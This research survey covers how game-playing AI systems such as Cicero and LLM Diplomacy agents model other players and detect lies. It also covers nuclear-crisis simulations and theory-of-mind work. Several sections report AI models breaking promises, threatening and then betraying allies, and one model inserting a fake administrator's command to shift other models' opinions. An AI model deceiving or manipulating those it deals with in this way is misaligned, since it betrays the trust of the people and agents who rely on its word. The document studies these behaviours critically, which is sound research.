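A parser extracts the orders that the sender proposes for both sides. CTRL-D then calculates three differences in value. In the notation below, *i* receives the offer and *j* makes it. A hat marks the orders in the proposal, and plain letters mark the orders each player might play otherwise.

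- Bait: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest
- Switch: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender betrays it
- Edge: uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), what a sender who plans to betray gains if the recipient accepts

With the values used earlier, Italy's offer to support Austria's march to Bohemia has a bait of 1, because if Italy is honest, marching is worth 1 to Austria and guarding Trieste is worth 0. The switch is 3, because Austria gets −2 instead of 1 if it marches and Italy attacks. The edge is also 3, because Italy's attack is worth 2 to Italy if Austria marches and −1 if Austria stays.

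The three numbers measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether Italy intends one, so they would not change if Italy meant every word. CTRL-D therefore passes them, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording, to a small neural network trained on human games in which the players had marked their own lies.

In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 as lies, and 19 of them were. Its warnings were therefore correct 95% of the time (its precision), but it caught only 24% of the lies (its recall). The one false alarm was a message from someone playing Germany who could have gained by betraying Russia but kept their word.

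Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small general-purpose language model, detected 55% of the lies when prompted to judge each message. But it labeled 45.5% of all messages deceptive, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal to evaluate, such as false excuses or pretended loyalty. When experts corrected the parser's output for the other 20, recall rose to 30%. On the larger collection of games that Meta had used, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders confirmed 73% of its warnings.

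The same calculation could help a player appear trustworthy. Before making an offer, Cicero could use its value function to work out how much it would gain by breaking the agreement, as a wary partner might. It could then prefer offers that leave it little to gain from betrayal, or move a threatening unit away before asking for trust. Cicero's published design predicts how a partner will respond to a message, but it doesn't use these or any other ways to make Cicero's promises easier to believe.

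## General-purpose language models as players

A general-purpose language model can play the full game without the special training or separate planner that Cicero relies on. A program describes the position in words, and the model replies with messages and orders.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built such a program and tested it with language models from that year. A model playing this way gets all its information about the current game from text, so the information it receives about the other players is easier to inspect than Cicero's.

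### What the model reads and writes

The prompt names the model's country and gives it the goal of controlling 18 supply centres. It lists the units, the owners of the centres, recent orders and their results, and the model's legal orders. It also describes each unit's surroundings. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the description includes the Austrian fleet in Trieste and mentions that the fleet could support or contest Italy's moves.

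Each turn has three steps:

1. All seven players write messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. The researchers' standard test allows three rounds of this.
2. Each model writes private notes. It summarises the negotiations, lists the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and updates its goals. It also rates every other player as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.
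3. The model receives its notes with the description of the board, reasons in writing and gives its orders.

The notes carry over from turn to turn, so the model has the lasting record of relationships that Cicero lacked. But the ratings cover only the model's own attitude to the other players. Italy's rating of Austria as friendly doesn't show whether Italy thinks Austria trusts it. A model may write about that in its diary, but the published instructions contain no request for this.

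Duffy and colleagues compared the ratings that players gave each other. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave the same rating they received 60–70% of the time. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in over 40% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one about 40% of the time. As models captured more centres, they increasingly rated the other players as enemies, although those players' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral.

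A mismatch doesn't mean that a model misjudged how others saw it. Italy may know that Austria considers it a friend and still call Austria an enemy because Italy is about to attack. Measuring this kind of knowledge would require asking each model to predict the ratings it receives.

### How well the models played

In the standard test, the model being tested always plays France. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, plays the other six countries. Each tested model plays 20 games, which end in 1925 at the latest. Its score is the number of years it survives plus the number of supply centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. The published scores appear to count years from 1900, so surviving until 1925 with ten centres would earn 35 points.

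OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2 (±3.1), followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 (±3.7). Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored lowest, with 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Because the opponents were so weak, the scores can't show how the models would do against people or Cicero.

Much of the models' weakness came from passivity. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, pushing harder for attack each time. In the last version, they claimed that holding never wins and called the units "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's hold rate fell to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three out of ten. The changes were about which orders to give, so the models improved a good deal without new information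 about how other players saw them.

A comparison of o3 with Kimi-K2 hints that relationships matter too. The other players rated o3 more favourably than Kimi-K2, even after allowing for the size of its forces. The researchers suspected that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from allies, so they repeated the test without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 points, which probably isn't.

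That fits their explanation, but Kimi-K2 might also have benefited more from being able to negotiate. They report no test of whether the two leads differ by more than chance.

### Broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify promises in the messages and check them against the sender's next orders. They tested four models over eight games each. Overall, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table breaks the results down by what the model promised.

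| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates can't be compared with the far lower ones measured in the games between Cicero and people, because those were shares of all messages, most of which probably contained no promise.

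The researchers suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most strategically and break those. Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write an order that exactly matches another player's move. The prompt's list of possible orders leaves out support for other players' units, so the model has to work out those orders itself. GPT-4o counts a missing support order as a broken promise, whether the model decided against giving support or failed to write the order.

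Some betrayals were clearly deliberate. Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Devstral-Small, playing Italy, complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. Its diary discussed which units could reach Rome.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself, and o3 later eliminated it. The researchers take the contrast as a sign that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents' strength. But they chose these two games as illustrations, and Kimi-K2 had a different country and military position in each, so its behaviour may have changed for reasons other than its opponent's strength.

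### Trying to change another player's opinion

A more controlled experiment began from a position in which all the other players considered Turkey an enemy. Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey. The researchers instructed the model playing Turkey to use a particular method to improve those relationships in one phase of negotiation. They repeated this 20 times for each method and counted a success whenever a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

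Sincere apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The researchers also had Turkey insert a fake administrator's command into its message, which succeeded about as often as the best other method and shifted the ratings more than twice as far. Duffy and colleagues give success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies.

The experiment shows that one model's messages can change what another model writes about it. It doesn't show whether the new rating would have led to different orders, because the experiment ended after the negotiation. The model playing Turkey also didn't have to work out its reputation, since it was told in its instructions that everyone was against it.

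In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from human games into eight tactics, which may overlap, and calculated how closely a player's use of each tactic in a game year correlated with the number of supply centres gained that year. Apologies and reasoning correlated about equally with these gains.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained |
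|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | Reports on a third player's moves | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculates about moves or justifies them | 0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret for a past move | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or its moves | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Encourages the recipient about its position | 0.15 |
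| Personal thoughts | Expresses opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

The relationships are weak. Even talk about moves accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. Eventual winners used the tactics more than losers throughout the game.

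The tactics may accompany success without causing it, as with the friendly messages in Cicero's training games. Players who write more use more of every tactic. The labels are also imperfect, because a language model with 8 billion parameters assigned them. In a check on 128 messages, the model agreed well with experts on apologies and compliments but less well on personal thoughts.

Li and colleagues also gave language models positions from the human games and asked them to write messages. The models used a different mix of tactics than people did, and further training on human messages brought their mix closer to the human one. This training made their style more human but may not have changed how well they understand the recipient.

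### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

None of the Diplomacy prompts includes a question about how others see the model. The simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) includes something close to this on every turn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

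Both sides choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The side that escalates further normally gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Each turn has three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model judges whether its rival's words match its actions, and assesses its own abilities. It also judges how well the rival predicts "MY moves" and assesses "MY credibility".
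2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and gives its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It announces an intention, known as the signal, then privately chooses an action, which may be different.

The models also receive a list of their rival's signals and actions over the last five turns. Major betrayals stay on record longer. At nuclear levels, there is a 5–15% chance that an accident makes an action more extreme than the model chose, and only the side responsible learns that it was an accident.

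The announcements can't deceive the rival about the current turn, because in the paper's detailed procedure each side sees the other's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action. A false announcement can still damage a model's credibility or make the model harder to predict. One passage of the paper, however, describes the announcements as a way to communicate within a turn.

| Model | Actions that matched its signal | Rival rated its signals highly credible | Rival rated them not credible |
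|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The ratings broadly matched the models' behavior, so a model could have estimated its own reputation fairly well from how often it had done what it announced.

### What the models wrote about their own reputations

The models often discussed how they appeared to their rivals. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne presents this as a deliberate use of self-awareness and compares it to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains from seeming irrational.

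A simpler explanation is that Gemini took its reputation for unpredictability from its instructions. The written profile of State Beta's leader describes him as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini used that exact phrase about itself on the first turn of a game, before it had done anything to earn a reputation. Claude, playing the same leader, also referred to its unpredictable reputation on a first turn. The rival's briefing contains a similar description, so Gemini was right that the other side would consider it unpredictable.

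The scenarios also encourage models to consider how they appear to others. In one, allies will reconsider their commitments if the leader looks weak, and in another, backing down will invite challenges from around the world. The prompts repeatedly raise credibility, and the reflection phase includes a question about how the opponent judges it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have considered credibility without being asked, although Payne calls their strategic assessments "unprompted" and writes that they discussed credibility spontaneously.

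Accidents provide a better test, because a model knows its action was unintended, while its rival sees the action but can't know that. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. This was a sensible inference, and the models did tend to mistake each other's accidents for deliberate aggression.

Claude drew a less convincing conclusion after an accident of its own. It worried that the escalation might have shown its rival that Claude was reluctant to escalate deliberately. The rival could have inferred this only if it knew the action was an accident, or perhaps by guessing from Claude's later restraint. Claude may have assumed that its rival had information only Claude had.

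GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a player whose accurate estimate of its opponent made little difference. In a game against Claude, it wrote that its opponent was probably looking for hesitation and "interpreting restraint as weakness". Claude's notes from games against GPT-5.2 show that Claude did see repeated restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 remained restrained and lost.

These examples don't show how accurate the models usually were. Payne recorded both players' reflections on every turn, so it should be possible to compare what a model wrote about its credibility with the rating its rival gave it, but the published accuracy figures cover only forecasts of the rival's actions. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the actual action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. Fifty points is a wide margin at the lower levels, where a limited border incursion has a value of 50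 and all-out conventional war 100.

Payne also uses reputation to explain why GPT-5.2 did better in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In his account, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of that, until a deadline led it to use this reputation against them in a surprise attack.

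Opponents sometimes cited GPT-5.2's past restraint just before losing. But in the quoted passages, the reasons it gave for its most extreme attack were the deadline and the territory it was losing. It announced the same level of attack that it chose, and an accident then escalated the attack to full nuclear war.

The scoring rule could also explain much of the change. A player that holds back tends to lose territory even if its rival has no opinion of it, and it gains territory when it starts to escalate. In games without a deadline, 43% of the time rivals considered GPT-5.2 highly likely to carry out its threats, slightly less than the 46% for Claude. GPT-5.2's high overall figure of 51% comes from the deadline games, in which it was far more aggressive.

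It is also uncertain whether the written reflections influenced the models' decisions. They could have, because the models wrote them first and received them again before choosing an action. As evidence that they did, Payne notes that Claude described a limit on its escalation and kept to it. But he acknowledges that GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

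To test whether a model's estimate of how others see it affects its play, researchers could change only its reflection. They could replace "my rival thinks I am bluffing" with "my rival believes my threats" and see whether the model chooses differently. They could also remove the questions about the rival's opinion and see whether the model wins less often.

### Telling a model who its opponents are

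In the passages quoted from the crisis games, the models write about rival leaders and states, not about rival AI systems. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested whether models play differently when told what kind of opponent they face. It used a game in which everyone picks a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all work this out and choose 33, the best guess is 22, and another step gives about 15. Players who repeat the reasoning indefinitely arrive at 0, the equilibrium. Most people stop after one or two steps, so a player's guess shows how much reasoning they expect from the others.

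Kim gave 28 models three versions of the instructions, 50 times each. The opponents were humans in one version, other AI models in another, and "AI models like you" in the third. The table shows the median guesses of six of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
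| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim calls the measure an AI Self-Awareness Index. A model counts as self-aware if it guesses significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. Of the 28 models, 21 met this standard. He concludes that these models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans.

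The large difference between guesses against humans and guesses against AIs doesn't require self-awareness. It only requires predicting that people will reason for a step or two and programs will go further, which a model could have learned to do from published discussions of the game. A guess of 20 is also exactly right if the human average is 30, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of people.

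Only the comparison between other AIs and AIs "like you" concerns the model itself, and the difference was small. Median guesses were an average of 1.15 points lower against AIs "like you", and 13 of the 21 models had the same median in both cases. Twelve of those medians were already 0, so they couldn't fall. Those 12 models' average guesses usually fell slightly, because they chose 0 more consistently against opponents like themselves.

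Even this may show that the models are more certain about how similar models will play, rather than that they have a higher opinion of themselves. A model that has just worked out that 0 is the equilibrium has good reason to expect similar models to do the same, but less reason to expect it of an unknown AI.

Small differences can also decide whether a model passes. Claude Opus 4.1 passed with a difference of a quarter of a point between the two kinds of AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly distinguished humans from AIs but failed because its difference between the two kinds of AI was half a point in the wrong direction. GPT-4.1 nano failed because it usually chose 0 against everyone, which is stronger evidence about its expectations of humans than about whether it has a model of itself. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on how the instructions are worded and may not extend to other tasks.

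The game had no real opponents, so the experiment changed only what each model was told about the others. To test whether a model can estimate how others see it, researchers could keep the same opponents but tell half of them that they are playing a person and the other half that they are playing an AI. A model that is told which group it faces should adjust its guess to what that group expects of it.

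## How deep a player's model of other players has to go

The games and experiments so far leave open whether a player needs an estimate of what others expect of it. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. The other players' actions depend on what they expect the solver to do.
2. The solver's best action depends on their actions.
3. Therefore the solver must represent what they expect it to do.

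The opening premise holds in any domain where other agents react to the solver, but it matters only if their expectations vary. If every Austria player trusted every Italy player equally, Italy could follow one fixed habit and would not need to estimate how much Austria trusts it.

The solver's best action also doesn't always change when the other players' actions do. In the deal over Bohemia, Italy gains by attacking whenever the chance *p* that Austria marches is above one half, so a message that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change Italy's best order. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player can ignore the opponent's expectations.

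The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises hold, because Italy needs only *p* and might be able to predict it without estimating what Austria believes.

The argument therefore also has to assume that estimating other players' expectations is the only way to predict their actions, or at least by far the best. To judge that assumption, we need to know what each layer of belief adds and how well a player can do without it.

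### Counting the levels

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) defines these layers precisely. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The agent has a belief, a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and updates it after each action and observation. A POMDP does not model other agents separately, so their actions count as random noise.

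The interactive version, or I-POMDP, extends the agent's beliefs to other agents. For agent *i* facing agent *j*, the possible states are

ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

Here S is the set of possible states of the physical world and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of *j*. A model can be a simple rule, such as "attacks half the time", or it can include *j*'s beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may include models of *i*, which may include models of *j*, and so on without end.

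Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the nesting finite by building it from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent about models up to level 1, and so on. The table applies these levels to Italy.

| Level | What Italy has beliefs about |
|---|---|
| 0 | The board, with Austria's orders as chance events |
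| 1 | Also what Austria believes about the board, with Italy's orders as chance events for Austria |
| 2 | Also what Austria believes about Italy, as a player with its own view of the board |
| 3 | Also what Austria believes Italy thinks of Austria |

Level 2 is the first level at which a player models how another player sees it. A level-1 Italy might know that Austria assumes Italian players keep their word 80% of the time, but this assumption is fixed, so Italy's messages can't change it. At level 2, Austria can revise its belief about Italy, and Italy can try to predict how.

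Suppose that in past games Austrian players have marched 70% of the time and Italian players have kept their promises 80% of the time. Level-0 players treat these figures as fixed odds. For simplicity, every other player assumes that its opponent is exactly one level lower. The payoffs are the same as before, so Austria marches if it thinks Italy is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise.

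| Level | Austria | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marches | Attacks |
| 1 | Guards, expecting an attack | Attacks, expecting a march |
| 2 | Guards, expecting an attack | Keeps its promise, expecting Austria to guard |
| 3 | Marches, expecting honesty | Keeps its promise, expecting Austria to guard |
| 4 | Marches, expecting honesty | Attacks, expecting a march |

The pattern repeats every four levels, so thinking further does not bring Italy closer to a final answer. Italy benefits from reasoning one level beyond the Austria it faces. Against a level-1 Austria that is guarding Trieste, a level-2 Italy would keep its promise and lose nothing, while a level-4 Italy would attack and lose a point.

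Modelling another agent's beliefs can also be useful without any model of oneself, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show with a game about a tiger. One of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. An agent can open a door or give up one point to listen for the tiger, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Two agents play, and when either opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door, so earlier growls become useless.

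An agent that treats the other agent as noise assumes that, each turn, the other has a 10% chance of opening the left door and a 10% chance of opening the right. A level-1 agent instead works out what the other has probably heard. In one case with two turns left, it estimates a total chance of only 3.4% that the other will open either door, so it can rely more on the growls it has heard itself. This raises its expected score, even though it doesn't estimate what the other agent thinks of it.

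Each level also adds computation. If an agent considers up to *M* models at every level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 problems at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5.

### What each extra level is worth

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measured the value of deeper reasoning in simulations of rock–paper–scissors and three other competitive games. Its agents had different orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

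Their numbering differs from the levels above. A zero-order agent predicts its opponent from the opponent's past moves. A first-order agent also uses its own past moves to estimate what the opponent expects it to do. It therefore already models how another player sees it, and corresponds roughly to level 2 of an I-POMDP.

In one example, an agent estimates from past games that its opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A zero-order agent would play paper, which has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

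A first-order agent with the same record also believes that the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. The opponent's best reply to those expectations is paper. The agent gives this prediction a weight of 0.9 and its record of past games a weight of 0.1, so it puts the chance of paper at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 93%, and plays scissors.

The agent's estimate of what its opponent expected changed its choice. The estimate is also easy to remove, because a first-order agent that gives it no weight plays exactly like a zero-order agent. Comparing the two agents is therefore the kind of controlled test that is missing for Cicero.

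In rock–paper–scissors, each pair of agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated this 500 times for every combination of learning speeds. An agent's learning speed, from 0 to 1, is the weight it gives to the latest game when it updates its beliefs. The table also includes Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round. The higher token wins. Scores run from −1 to 1.

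| Agent and opponent | Rock–paper–scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First-order against zero-order | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.1, and wins almost every game if both learn fast | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second-order against first-order | Clearly ahead, by slightly less | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.12, with an average score 0.13 lower than in the row above |
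| Third-order against second-order | Small lead, with a score above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns | Very small lead, with a score above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fourth-order against third-order | No advantage, and the faster learner tends to win | No advantage |

Orders of theory of mind beyond the second add much less. The third-order agent's lead was small even in a version of rock–paper–scissors with five moves, which suggests that the standard game's three moves, which leave little room for different predictions, may not fully explain the drop. In another version, where each move loses to two others, opponents were harder to predict and theory of mind generally helped less. Second-order agents that learned slowly even lost to first-order ones.

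Each agent assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as it does. This is usually false, but in rock–paper–scissors the mistake barely hurt a first-order agent's performance, because the agent only needs to predict which of three moves its opponent will make next.

These games are zero-sum, and a player who chooses at random breaks even on average. The simulations therefore show how much an agent can gain from a predictable opponent, but not that it needs theory of mind to avoid losing.

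Negotiation is closer to Diplomacy. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses a trading game called Colored Trails. Two players, each with four coloured chips and a private goal, start in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles. To step onto a tile, a player must use up a chip of the same colour. Each step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and every unused chip is worth 50. The players take turns making offers until they agree or one of them withdraws.

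First-order theory of mind helped agents only a little in this game, but second-order helped them greatly. De Weerd and colleagues explain that second-order agents could reason about how to communicate their interests. If a player asks for a grey chip, for example, the partner may infer that the player's route crosses grey tiles and suggest a better trade. A player that anticipates this inference can choose an offer partly for what it reveals. The human participants also used second-order reasoning when they negotiated with programs capable of it.

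An earlier study by the group, *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), found diminishing returns above the second order in trading as well. Even up to the second order, deeper reasoning isn't always better. De Weerd and colleagues cite other researchers' work on a cooperative game in which the stable population was two-thirds second-order agents and one-third first-order agents.

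*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022) reports that theory of mind added little benefit when the environment was highly predictable. It helped more when the environment had many features that changed over time, because agents without theory of mind then found it harder to predict others.

### Learning the right conduct from reward

The strongest argument against needing a model of other players is that a player can learn from reward alone how to behave towards opponents who react to it. Rock–paper–scissors is a simple example.

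A zero-order agent with a learning speed of 1 expects you to repeat your last move and plays whatever beats it. If you have just played paper, it will play scissors, so rock wins. Three rules are therefore enough to win every game against it: rock after paper, scissors after rock, and paper after scissors. An agent could find these rules by trial and error and would then do at least as well as a first-order agent, without estimating what anyone believes.

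The rules work because this opponent's expectations depend entirely on your last move. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the same rules produce one win, one draw and one loss in every three games. A first-order agent would notice that its predictions were failing and start playing paper every time. But a learner with some memory could also train against both kinds of opponent and learn to tell them apart.

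In Colored Trails, de Weerd and colleagues' zero-order agents learn which offers tend to succeed, and the researchers note that such an agent might come to behave like a more sophisticated one. Second-order agents still had a large advantage. The game has more than 10¹⁶ possible boards, and no agent saw the same negotiation twice, so habits from earlier games may have helped little. A large neural network can generalise much better than these simple learners, so its disadvantage might be smaller.

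In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study what learning of this kind can achieve in general. They call a learning process uncoupled if how a player adjusts its policy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. It may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, so the player can see what the others do without knowing why.

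"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled process of a broad type always leads to an equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A process is uncoupled if the way each player changes policy doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. The result covers uncoupled processes in which policies change smoothly and each change depends only on the current policies.

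One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If all their payoffs are equal, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action half the time. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Raise one of player 3's payoffs by about 4%. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first action 51% of the time, and the others stay at 50%.
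2. A process that always reaches equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 51% in this altered game.
3. Player 1's adjustments can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.
4. The same applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects a small error of its own while the others are at 50%.

A matrix describes how small errors grow or shrink near the equilibrium. Step 4 makes its diagonal entries all zero, so its eigenvalues, which determine whether errors grow, add up to zero. For every error to die out, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. The process therefore can't reliably settle at the equilibrium.

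Uncoupled learning can still reach correlated equilibria, in which players base their choices on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. It can also reach Nash equilibria in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where players can work out their opponent's payoffs from their own. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds can reach a Nash equilibrium without randomised choices, if the game has one.

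The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim about self-knowledge. Uncoupled players don't know what others want, which is different from not knowing what others expect of them. A player can also do well without reaching an equilibrium, as BRBot did in the no-press tournament.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

A network trained by reward may still contain a model of other players, even though its designers never added one. If players' beliefs help predict their actions, training could produce a representation of those beliefs in the network's weights. A network with billions of parameters is large enough to hold such a representation, unlike the three rules for rock–paper–scissors.

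Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read information from a network's internal activity. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses the formula

f(x) = σ(xθ + b)

Here *x* is a list of numbers produced by an attention head, one of many small units that a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Training sets the weights θ and the constant *b*. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers treated as the probability that, for example, a character holds a particular belief. They trained a separate probe for each attention head in a model that processes video, and the probes for many of the heads accurately predicted the main character's beliefs.

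*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied the method to two fairly small text models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The models read false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event and so believes something the reader knows is false. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models seemed to represent the character's belief separately from the reader's knowledge.

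The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity in the directions the probes had found, a technique known as steering. This changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, including types of question not used to train the probe.

An accurate probe shows only that a simple classifier can read the information from the network's activity, and the network may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanies a false belief, such as a sentence about the character leaving the room. Steering is better evidence because it shows that changing this activity changes the answers, though it may also affect other information. If a probe finds nothing, the information could still be elsewhere in the network or in a more complicated form.

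In the 2024 paper's title, "self" refers to the model's own view as a reader who knows the whole story. The characters have no beliefs about the model, so these experiments test whether it represents other people's beliefs, not whether it represents their beliefs about it.

In Diplomacy, the equivalent would be to probe a model playing Italy for what Austria expects of Italy. Experimenters would keep the board and Italy's plans the same and vary the messages Austria receives. If steering then changed Italy's orders in the expected way, that would be good evidence that the model uses an estimate of what Austria expects of Italy.

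Such an estimate might not be very reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' representations of the reader's view are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt. Models also don't always act on their correct predictions of someone's state of mind, which may explain GPT-5.2's restraint in the nuclear crisis games.

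### When both players model each other

A player that reasons one step beyond its opponent has a clear advantage, but two players can't both be one step ahead. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes the problem for computer programs. If program A predicts program B by simulating it, and B does the same to A, neither simulation ever ends. A perfect prediction method would also lead to a contradiction, because a program could use it to predict its own next action and then do the opposite.

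Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid the endless regress by stopping at a finite level. But a level-2 player considers only opponents up to level 1, so it can never correctly model an opponent who reasons as it does.

Economists call a more general form of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games in which players update their beliefs about each other and always choose a best response. They showed that play comes to resemble an equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that the player assigns some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

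Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this requirement is hard to meet. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a particular sense, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use.

Suppose Austria considers three possible Italian strategies: always keep promises, always attack, or copy whatever Austria did last time. Austria's best plan is to find out which one Italy is following and respond accordingly. This plan is more complicated than any of the three. If Italy has a similar list for Austria, each will choose a plan that isn't on the other's list. Adding these new plans to both lists doesn't help if the best responses then become more complicated too.

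Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a broader set of conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, is more optimistic, arguing that players only need to be able to learn optimal strategies, not every possible one. This can work in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players mainly need to match each other's choices.

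*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves the problem in theory with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Given a program and a threshold, the oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

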